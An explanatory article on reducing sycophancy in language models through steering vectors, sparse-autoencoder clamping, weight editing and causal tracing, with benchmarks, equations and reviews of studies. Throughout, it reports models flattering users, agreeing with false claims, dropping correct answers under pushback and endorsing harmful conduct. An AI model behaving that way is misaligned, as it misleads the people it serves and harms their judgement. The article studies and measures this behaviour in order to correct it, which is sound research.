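# Controlling a language model's behaviour with steering vectors, sparse autoencoder features, causal tracing or weight editing

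## Sycophancy and four ways of working inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on one that a developer has trained to answer users. To change how a model behaves, developers usually rewrite its instructions or train it further. They can also alter the numbers it computes while it runs, or edit a small part of its weights, the numbers set by training. Sycophancy is a useful test case for these internal methods. It is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to a user at the expense of truth or useful advice, and developers can easily overcorrect it.

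*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement with a correct claim, and uses the subtraction 18 − 12 to illustrate sycophantic agreement. Suppose a user says the answer is 5 in one conversation and 6 in another, and each time asks whether the model agrees. A sound model disagrees with 5 and agrees with 6, while a sycophantic model agrees with both. A model that has been corrected too crudely disagrees with both, and a test that used only the false claim would count it as a success.

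### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer reads the lists, computes a correction to each one and adds it on. Researchers call the resulting running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

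A layer makes its corrections in two steps. First, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the word "agree", for example, a head may fetch what the stream holds at "5". Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of large matrices, works on each token separately. Much of the research on editing facts starts from the idea that MLP weights hold associations, such as the link between a landmark and its city. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that the residual stream at a token combines information from all the text before it with signals about the tokens likely to come next. This makes the stream a natural place to look for a behaviour and to intervene on it.

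The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input until someone changes them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, at each layer for each token. The two subtraction prompts use the same weights, and their activations differ only from the "5" or "6" onwards. A change to the weights stays in the model's file, whereas a change to the activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it.

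### The four families

A steering vector is a fixed direction that a developer adds to a model's activations while the model runs. The most common method is to average the activations on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average on examples that do not, which gives a mean-difference vector. Before adding the vector, the developer multiplies it by a number called the steering strength, or α. The size of α determines how strong the effect is, and its sign determines whether the model moves towards the behaviour or away from it.

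A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with its own direction and an activation value for each token. Some features respond to things a person can recognise, such as flattery. A developer can clamp such a feature, fixing its value at a chosen number, such as zero, while the model runs. The appeal over a plain steering vector is that the developer can inspect what a feature responds to before acting on it.

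Weight editing makes a lasting, targeted change to some of the model's parameters without general retraining. Researchers first developed it to change single facts, such as which city the model says a monument is in. Using it on sycophancy is more ambitious because a habit of agreeing shows up on every subject a user might raise.

Causal tracing means restoring or swapping internal activations one place at a time to see which of them change the output. It shows which parts of the computation a behaviour depends on, without changing the model. Anyone who steers or edits a model has to choose where to do it, and tracing is one way to choose. Another is trial and error. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tried several steering strengths at every layer of three models, discarded settings that spoiled the output, and kept the layer where steering moved the answers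 most. A third is a gradient-based approximation that scores thousands of components with little compute, which Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used to rank individual neurons and attention heads.

### Forms of sycophancy and how researchers measure them

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models openly giving in to the user on a checkable claim, while only one dealt with subtle deference to a user's supposed competence. Five forms of sycophancy matter most for comparing interventions.

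The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated opinion. In the standard test, a user describes their background and beliefs, asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research, and offers two answers. Neither answer has to be correct, so the score is how often the model picks the user's side, and 50% is neutral. Yang and colleagues measured scores between 91.7% and 93.5% for the finished versions of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

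A model that agrees with a false claim, such as "18 − 12 is 5", may be sycophantic, or it may be unable to do the sum. To separate the two, Vennemeyer and colleagues keep only the questions that a model answers correctly when the user offers no view.

A third form of sycophancy is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Ma and colleagues tested this with a two-turn exchange in which the user proposes a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers, Llama-3.2-3B 73.6%, Gemma-3-4B 49.9% and Qwen3-8B 17.1%. The rate also varied with the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 43.7% of its correct answers to questions about popular misconceptions and 91.2% to fact-verification questions.

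Inflated praise is harder to score because the same words can suit one person and flatter another. "Great job" may be fair praise for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but probably not for an engineer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how much praise a contribution warrants from its quality and the ability expected of the user, and counts only the excess. By this measure, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry.

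The last form of sycophancy is validating a person's conduct. The benchmark *ELEPHANT* (2025) treats it as excessive protection of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. Much of its material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In one test, researchers give the model the same quarrel twice, told once from each side, and ask for a one-word verdict. A model that clears both parties has contradicted itself, so the test needs no outside standard of right conduct.

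Forced choices like that verdict are easy and unambiguous to score, but few users ask for a single letter or word. For free text, researchers usually have a second language model judge each reply against a written rubric. How far to trust the judge depends on the rubric. On inflated praise, GPT-5.4 judging without a special framework scored 0.700 against human labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the method that Vennemeyer and colleagues built around warranted praise reached 0.919. Even two teachers with over 30 years' experience each, given the same replies, reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.581, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

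Different tests of sycophancy can give opposite results. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a test of pushback on factual answers, and as the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed over whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts as sycophancy. If a steering vector lowers a model's sycophancy score on forced-choice opinion questions, this shows only that it works on questions of that kind, and separate tests are needed to show any broader effect.

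### The scale of the problem

The most widely cited figures measure how often models approve of what users have done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". They sided with the poster in 51% of cases on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed the action 47% of the time when given statements describing deceit, illegality or other harm.

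For general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the study's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline. The average gap of 48 therefore appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models' average near 87%. The rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. For the median model, the calculation included only 885 replies to the 3,027 advice questions, so the rates show how often models endorse the user's action when they take a side, and are less informative about how often they take one.

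The study also tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read a reply to an imagined quarrel, and others discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the two experiments with imagined quarrels and by 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make repairs, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, since participants often took neutral replies for approval, and all participants were in the United States. The preference for flattering answers still matters when choosing an intervention, because users will tend to rate a model's replies lower if the intervention succeeds in reducing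 sycophancy.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

Any method that works inside the model has to outperform two simpler ones. The first is prompting, for which a direct instruction not to be sycophantic is a weak baseline. In the experiments of *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged disputes in which one party was the user. When told not to be sycophantic, Qwen2.5-7B still sided overwhelmingly with the user, while GPT-4.1 turned against the user. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) also found that a direct instruction gave moderate reductions and sometimes backfired. But when they prompted the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell close to zero across six models, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

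The second baseline is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples or rewards chosen for the purpose. It can take little compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effects of fine-tuning can also extend to situations that weren't in the training. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with a reward that scored resistance to pressure separately from factual correctness and three other qualities. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a benchmark that used a form of pressure not included in the training.

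Developers could also act earlier. Yang and colleagues found that after ordinary training on example conversations, their three models had already reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores. The models had not yet gone through preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers and which many researchers blame for sycophancy. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

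### Five yardsticks

The same five criteria apply to the internal methods and both baselines: effect on the target behaviour, specificity, coherence and retained capability, generalisation to new inputs, and resources required.

Effect is the change in the sycophancy rate relative to the same model without the intervention. The starting rate matters. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to hold on to correct answers. The training made the two Llama models and Gemma yield less often on all four sets of questions, but it made Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training, yield more often on all four.

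Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour without changing others. For sycophancy, the behaviours most at risk are agreeing with a user who is right and changing an answer when the evidence warrants it. After the same fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 points less often on fact-verification questions, but it also became 48.9 to 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user supplied a relevant passage. Most of the apparent improvement was a general resistance to changing answers. Steering can fail in a similar way. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested both sides of each topic and found that a steering vector against sycophancy also reduced the model's agreement that the Earth is round.

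Coherent text is fluent, on topic and well formed. A strong push on the activations can destroy this coherence, but forced-choice tests may not show the damage because the scorer compares only the two permitted letters. Yang and colleagues therefore rejected any setting at which the combined probability of those two letters fell below half its normal level. Checking whether the model has kept its capabilities requires a separate test, with ordinary questions and no user pressure. On this test, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.1 points of accuracy in fact verification and gained 7.8 on questions about obscure people and things.

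Laboratory prompts are short and have no conversation history, so real use is a demanding test of whether results generalise. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave models a memory profile of each person before asking for advice. Agreement sycophancy rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared consumer websites with the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, and found that social sycophancy was generally higher on the websites. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern in two-sided quarrels, clearing both parties in 43% of cases on its website and in 82.3% through its programming interface.

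A method's practical demands include the examples and computation needed to prepare it, any slowdown on each reply, and the work of redoing it when the developer releases a new model. They also include access to the model. Any user can change a prompt, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. Steering, clamping and weight editing require control over the running model or its weights, so in practice only the developer can use them unless the weights are public.

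## What the mathematics says about changing activations and changing weights

Steering, clamping and weight editing all change the activations that a model's later layers receive. They look similar when written in a common notation, and differ mainly in whether the size of the change depends on the input. That difference matters for sycophancy, because the aim is to change the model's reply to a false claim but not its reply to a true one.

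Let h be the residual stream activation at one layer for one token, a column of d numbers (d = 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and let h′ be the activation after an intervention. The rest of the model computes its output from these activations, so two interventions that give the same h′ for every token have the same effect, however a developer implements them.

### Steering, clamping and editing in one notation

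Steering with a vector v at strength α gives:

h′ = h + αv

The added vector αv does not depend on the activation h, so it is the same whether the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, claims that it is 6, or asks for a poem.

Clamping takes a few more steps. An SAE encodes h as feature values z₁(h), z₂(h) and so on, and decodes them into an approximation of h:

ĥ = z₁(h)d₁ + z₂(h)d₂ + … + a

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, d₂ that of feature 2, and a is a constant vector. The approximation always misses something, and the missing part is the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. If a developer passed on only the approximation, the model would lose whatever the SAE had failed to capture, and its behaviour could change before anyone had touched a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a procedure that avoids this. They compute e, replace the value of the chosen feature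 f with a number c, decode, and add e back. Only the term for f has changed, and ĥ + e is h, so:

h′ = ĥ − z_f(h)d_f + c·d_f + e = h + (c − z_f(h))d_f

Clamping always moves the activation along d_f, by an amount that depends on the feature's current value. Suppose the feature has the value 8 on one token and 0 on another. Clamping it to 0 moves the first activation by −8d_f and leaves the second unchanged. Clamping it to 20 moves them by 12d_f and 20d_f. A sparse feature is off on most tokens, and on those tokens clamping it to a positive value c is the same as ordinary steering with v = d_f and α = c. Turning a sparse feature up therefore changes the activations on almost every token, including the many that turning it off would leave unchanged.

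Clamping a feature to c does not guarantee that the encoder will return c if it is run again on the edited activation. An SAE measures a feature with one set of weights and writes it with another, so the second pass may return a different value for that feature, and may also change the values of other features whose encoder weights overlap with d_f.

A weight edit changes a matrix W that turns an input x into an output Wx. The simplest kind is a rank-one edit, which adds the product of a column u and a row kᵀ:

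W′ = W + ukᵀ, and so W′x = Wx + (k·x)u

The dot product k·x multiplies the matching entries of k and x and adds the results. It is large when x points along k, zero when the two are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. The edit therefore moves the output along u by an amount proportional to k·x. A LoRA of rank r adds r such rank-one edits to the matrix. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts steering vectors into rank-one edits of this form.

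The two descriptions are easily mistaken for different things, as a much-discussed example from late 2026 shows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a short program that altered some MLP matrices of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and so improved its mathematics, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself in loops. The LessWrong post *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit is equivalent to a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation, though admirers had taken it for a new kind of "native" weight editing. The edit could be made more effective by training the vector that sets the strength, which corresponds to k, while keeping the direction of the push.

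A constant push is even easier to move into the weights. Many linear layers compute Wx + b, where b, the bias, is a list of constants. If a developer steers the output of such a layer, then

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

and saving b + αv in place of b gives the same model as adding αv at every step. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to bring several methods under one formula, in which the change to a layer's output is

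Δh = m₁(ΔW)x + m₂Δb

with m₁ and m₂ as adjustable strengths. Steering changes only the bias, LoRA in its usual form changes only the matrix, and ordinary fine-tuning of the layer may change both. They also differ in how many numbers the developer has to find. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a steering vector has 4,096 entries, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536 and a full update has about 16.8 million.

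So changing an activation and changing a weight differ partly in where the developer stores the change. This matters in practice because a stored bias acts on every token of every conversation, whereas steering code can be set to start after the user's message ends or to run only for some users. Llama models have no bias terms in these layers, so the developer would have to add one. A rank-one edit can also approximate a bias if all the inputs x have nearly the same component along some direction k, since k·x is then nearly constant.

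Clamping can't be written as a single matrix in the same way, because the SAE's encoder sets every value below a threshold to zero, which a matrix can't do. If the feature's value were a linear function of h, z_f(h) = k·h + s, then clamping it to zero would subtract (k·h + s)d_f, which is a rank-one edit plus a constant.

### A worked example with two claims

An imaginary model has an activation h made up of only two numbers. The first measures the model's readiness to agree, and the model agrees whenever this number is above zero. The second measures how wrong the user's claim appears, and it is positive for a false claim. The activation is (2, 1) when the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and (2, −1) when the user says it is 6. The model agrees both times. For simplicity, every change acts directly on h, so a rank-one edit gives h′ = h + (k·h)u.

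| Change | User says 5 | User says 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1): agrees | (2, −1): agrees |
| Fixed vector, αv = (−3, 0) | (−1, 1): disagrees | (−1, −1): disagrees |
| Rank-one edit, k = (0, 1), u = (−3, 0) | (−1, 1): disagrees | (5, −1): agrees |
| Rank-one edit, k = (1, 2), u = (−0.75, 0) | (−1, 1): disagrees | (2, −1): agrees |
| Feature with z = 3 × second number (if positive) and d = (1, 0), clamped to 0 | (−1, 1): disagrees | (2, −1): agrees |

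The fixed vector removes the sycophancy by making the model disagree with everyone. The edit with k = (0, 1) gives the right answer both times, but it also raises readiness to agree with the true claim from 2 to 5, because k·h is −1 for that claim and the push reverses. Choosing k = (1, 2) avoids this because it is perpendicular to the true claim's activation, (2, −1), so the edit leaves that activation unchanged. The clamp also leaves it unchanged, because of its threshold.

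Both repairs can have side effects. An edit affects every input that has a component along k, including inputs nobody considered when choosing the edit. Suppose the same model has the activation (4, 0) while replying to a user who has asked for encouragement and made no claim. The edit with k = (1, 2) would lower the first number from 4 to 1. The clamp would leave the activation unchanged, but only because the feature happens to be off in this example.

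A fixed vector can sometimes correct the answer to a false claim without spoiling the answer to a true one. If the false claim had started at (1, 1) and the true one at (4, −1), adding (−2, 0) would have left the first numbers at −1 and 2, and the model would have answered both correctly. The vector still shifts both claims equally, but the false claim started closer to the point where the answer flips. Buchan's steering vector also made a model less likely to agree that the Earth is round, which is consistent with true and false claims starting at similar distances from that point.

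If the model cannot do the sum, both claims may produce the same activation h, say (2, 0). A vector, a clamp or an edit cannot fix this, because any rule that depends only on h gives the same result for both claims.

### Where steering and fine-tuning coincide

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, and these changes interact, so the exact identities no longer apply. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how far activation changes can reproduce fine-tuning. In the paper, "steering" includes both fixed vectors and adapters, which are small trained networks that compute a different change for each activation.

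Their analysis starts with the MLP. In most current models its output is W_d·m, where

m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

The matrices W_g and W_u read the activation h, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_d writes the result back to the stream. When changes are small, we can ignore their products and use a first-order approximation. Shifting the input by Δh changes what the two reading matrices compute by W_g·Δh and W_u·Δh. Fine-tuning those matrices changes it by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h, which affect the output in the same way. Fine-tuning the writing matrix adds another term, (ΔW_d)m, where m is the vector that W_d multiplies. Shifting the activation before the MLP produces no matching term, but shifting it after the MLP can supply one.

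This match in form does not make a steering vector equivalent to fine-tuning. The term (ΔW_g)h varies with h, so a vector added to imitate it generally has to vary too. An unrestricted added vector can always imitate fine-tuning, because it can be set at each token to the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. Adila and colleagues call this an oracle and use it only for theory, since computing it requires the fine-tuned model.

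They also used the analysis to choose where to apply the push. In a Llama model, the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output. The rest came from attention and from what the residual stream already held. They therefore put their adapters at the end of each layer, after the model has added these together. They tested the adapters on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using six tests of reading, common sense, science, mathematics and nested lists. On average, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters.

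Fixed vectors, with one trained per layer, did worse by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that gap comes from having fewer parameters, since the smallest adapters, which have nearly as few, fell 0.9 to 2.8 points short. These scores measure accuracy on tasks the models were trained for. They don't measure side effects, and none of the tasks involves a user who might be wrong.

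Adila and colleagues also prove that each approach can produce functions the other cannot. Their simplified layer outputs x + W₂F(x), where x is the input carried forward by the residual stream and F(x) is the features the MLP computes from it. Fine-tuning W₂ changes how much of each feature the layer adds but leaves x unchanged. An adapter that multiplies the layer's output by a matrix cannot change x and W₂F(x) separately.

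In a one-dimensional example, let F(x) be x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and let the layer output x + F(x), which is 2x for positive inputs and x for negative ones. Suppose the developer wants 3x everywhere. Fine-tuning the weight on F can turn 2x into 3x, but it has no effect on negative inputs, where F is 0. Multiplying the output by 3 instead gives 3x for negative inputs but 6x for positive ones. Combining the two methods, by setting the weight on F to 0 and then multiplying the output by 3, gives 3x everywhere.

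Multiplying the output by A and replacing W₂ with A⁻¹B gives Ax + BF(x) for any matrices A and B, provided A has an inverse. This condition is why the theorem covers "almost any" combination. The printed proof has A − I where it needs A, but the conclusion still holds. The result also assumes that F stays fixed, whereas real fine-tuning can change the matrices inside it.

When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA, which changes weights, together with an adapter, which changes activations, the two tended to learn the same directions and gained little from each other. So they added a constraint that forced the adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to the LoRA's. Across three models and three tasks, the constrained version beat unconstrained joint training in seven of nine comparisons. Against all the alternatives, including full fine-tuning and a larger LoRA, it had the highest score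 in three comparisons and tied for the highest in two. It led by 0.1 to 0.6 points in those three, and its largest loss was 5.0 points, on a commonsense test with the smallest Llama. The theory explains why the two approaches can complement each other, but these results are weak evidence that developers should combine them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The algebra defines h + αv but doesn't establish whether adding v has a consistent meaning in the model. Much of the work on steering and SAEs assumes that it does, based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a trained network represents concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, describes two parts of this hypothesis. A network represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept, or its confidence that the concept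 is present, by the length of the vector. If both parts hold, doubling α strengthens the same behaviour, and adding an "honest" vector to a "brief" vector makes the model's answers both honest and brief.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRAs and direct weight changes on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured how strongly each model preferred an answer showing a target trait to one showing its opposite. With all three methods, the log-odds of that preference (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. The model's ability to give a valid answer of either kind was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction.

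To explain this, Xu and colleagues suppose that normal activations lie in or near a limited region, and that a strong push moves them outside it, where the later layers have not learned to handle them. Their formula fits most of the curves closely (R² above 0.95), but it has several adjustable parameters on each side of zero, so the fit only weakly supports this geometric explanation. Each layer also rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, which may explain part of the flattening more simply. When αv is very large, h makes up little of the rescaled stream, so later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the user wrote.

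Flattening is still compatible with a direction having one meaning. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges that idea more directly. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, trained a single vector together with four strengths on common language models. Each strength steered the model towards only one of four tasks, such as negative sentiment, and the task was different each time. Making the vector longer therefore changed the task instead of intensifying the same behaviour. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but adding them together steered the model towards a third task unrelated to either.

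A simple calculation shows how a network can do this. Let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that many networks apply to their hidden units. Then

ReLU(α − 1) − 2·ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, falls back to 0 at α = 3 and stays there. Three hidden units are enough to produce a behaviour that appears only in a narrow band of strengths, and one MLP layer in a language model has thousands of units.

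Hewitt's vectors may be artificial, because he used gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, to search for vectors with these odd properties. An average over real examples might never have them. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are not obviously more natural, that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear. His experiments show that not all directions are, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary mean-difference vector changes its meaning with strength.

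Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, statistically tested the hypothesis that a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept. If it does, an SAE should break the vector down into features for the same concept. Across 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. An incomplete SAE could also explain this result. As Jørgensen and Hansen note, an SAE's features are not guaranteed to include everything a model represents, and a feature missing from the dictionary cannot appear in the breakdown.

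Additive steering often works without the hypothesis, but a developer cannot assume that a result at one strength holds at another. A vector that reduces sycophancy at α = 2 needs testing again at α = 6, for both remaining sycophancy and other effects. A sum of two vectors also needs testing, even if each vector has passed its own tests.

### What only experiments can settle

In the two-dimensional example, the gated changes worked because the activations for the true and false claims differed along a known direction. Whether a real model's activations do so depends on the model and can't be derived from the equations.

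How a developer finds the vector matters as much as the form of the intervention. On a personality test where the unmodified Gemma model scored 50%, Xu and colleagues got 53% with a mean-difference vector and 97% to 99% with vectors trained on three different objectives. All four vectors were added to the activations in the same way, as h + αv. Averaging can fail because it cancels out opposite differences between pairs of examples. If one pair differs by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0), and the second component is lost. Consistent with this, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between training examples point in similar directions, and is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

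Even a good average direction may fail on particular inputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) observes that the same vector for the same concept can succeed on one sample and fail on another, and proposes a different geometry to explain why. Two methods that share a formula can also behave differently on new inputs. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, changes to the weights often generalised further than activation steering, on behaviours including sycophancy.

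The answer can also differ between layers. At an early layer, the model may not have computed the sum yet, so the activations for "5" and "6" don't indicate which claim is true, and an edit there could be useless. A few layers later, the activations may have separated, and the same edit could be selective. Near the end, the reply may already be settled, and the edit could come too late.

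## Whether causal tracing shows where to intervene

A developer could use causal tracing to find the activations that carry the information behind a behaviour, and steer or edit the model there instead of trying every layer. Experiments on factual knowledge have shown that the original form of tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed, although some later methods of locating a mechanism have led to better edits. For sycophancy, researchers have found small groups of attention heads that carry a user's opinion, but have not yet shown that intervening on those heads works better than intervening elsewhere.

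### Three runs and an indirect effect

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls facts. They ran the model three times on each prompt. In the clean run, they gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model no longer had the information that identifies the landmark. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one clean activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. If "Seattle" became likely again, the restored activation carried information that the noise had destroyed.

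Let P be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run and P′ its probability after the restoration. Then:

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect = P′ − P*

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. They then restored the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers, centred on layer 17, at the last token of the subject's name. This raised the probability to 15.0%, an indirect effect of about 6.5 points, or roughly a third of the total. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered at most 1.6 points. Restoring the output of a single MLP usually had almost no effect, which suggests that the model builds up a fact over several layers.

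From this pattern, Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a fact when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They then edited single MLPs with ROME, their method for rewriting one fact in the weights. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at that token and around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked. Because the average results of tracing and editing agreed, tracing seemed to show where to edit.

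### Patching between paired prompts

Noise can produce activations that the model would never compute from ordinary text. Many later researchers therefore use activation patching with two real prompts that differ in one respect, copying activations from one run into the other. In a standard task, one prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary", and the other has different names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that the advantage of such pairs is that every component takes a value it would have on some actual input.

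Researchers can copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, or the reverse. If a clean activation restores the right answer in the corrupted run, it is enough to restore the behaviour under those conditions. The behaviour depends on a clean activation if replacing it with the corrupted one spoils the answer in the clean run, which *HydraHead* (2026) calls causal necessity. The two tests can give different results, for example when two components carry the same information and either one is enough to produce the answer.

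Researchers usually score the result by a difference in logits, the scores a model gives to each possible token before turning them into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The share of the behaviour that a patch recovers is

(Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

If the right answer leads by 4 in the clean run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 1 after the patch, the share is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half.

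Each place needs its own run, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) identifies as the method's main drawback. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient, which measures how much the score m would change for a tiny change in each activation. For an activation a, the estimate is

m(a clean) − m(a corrupted) ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∇m

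with the gradient ∇m taken at the corrupted activation. This treats m as a straight line, and a network's response may be far from straight. Suppose m is zero until a reaches 1 and then rises by one for each unit, while a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The true effect of the patch is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching misses the component entirely. Averaging gradients at several points along the way, a technique called integrated gradients, reduces the error. With five points at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.8.

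### Hase and colleagues' test of tracing as a guide to editing

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the link held for individual facts. If it did, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change by editing that layer than a fact with a weak effect there.

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset, which pairs each fact with a false answer for the editor to insert. GPT-J completed all 652 facts correctly before editing, so there was knowledge to locate. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, took the largest effect at any token, and divided it by the probability that the noise had removed. Then they edited the fact at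 nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raised this probability from 0.01 to 0.95 would score 0.94/0.99, or about 95%.

ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer but the last. Tracing, however, had placed many of the facts well outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to find how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explained:

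| Predictor | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect explained another 0.1 percentage points of the variation in ROME's success. The layer itself explained a very high share, but much of the variation probably comes from layer 28, because ROME succeeded almost everywhere else. The other layers therefore had few failures for tracing to predict.

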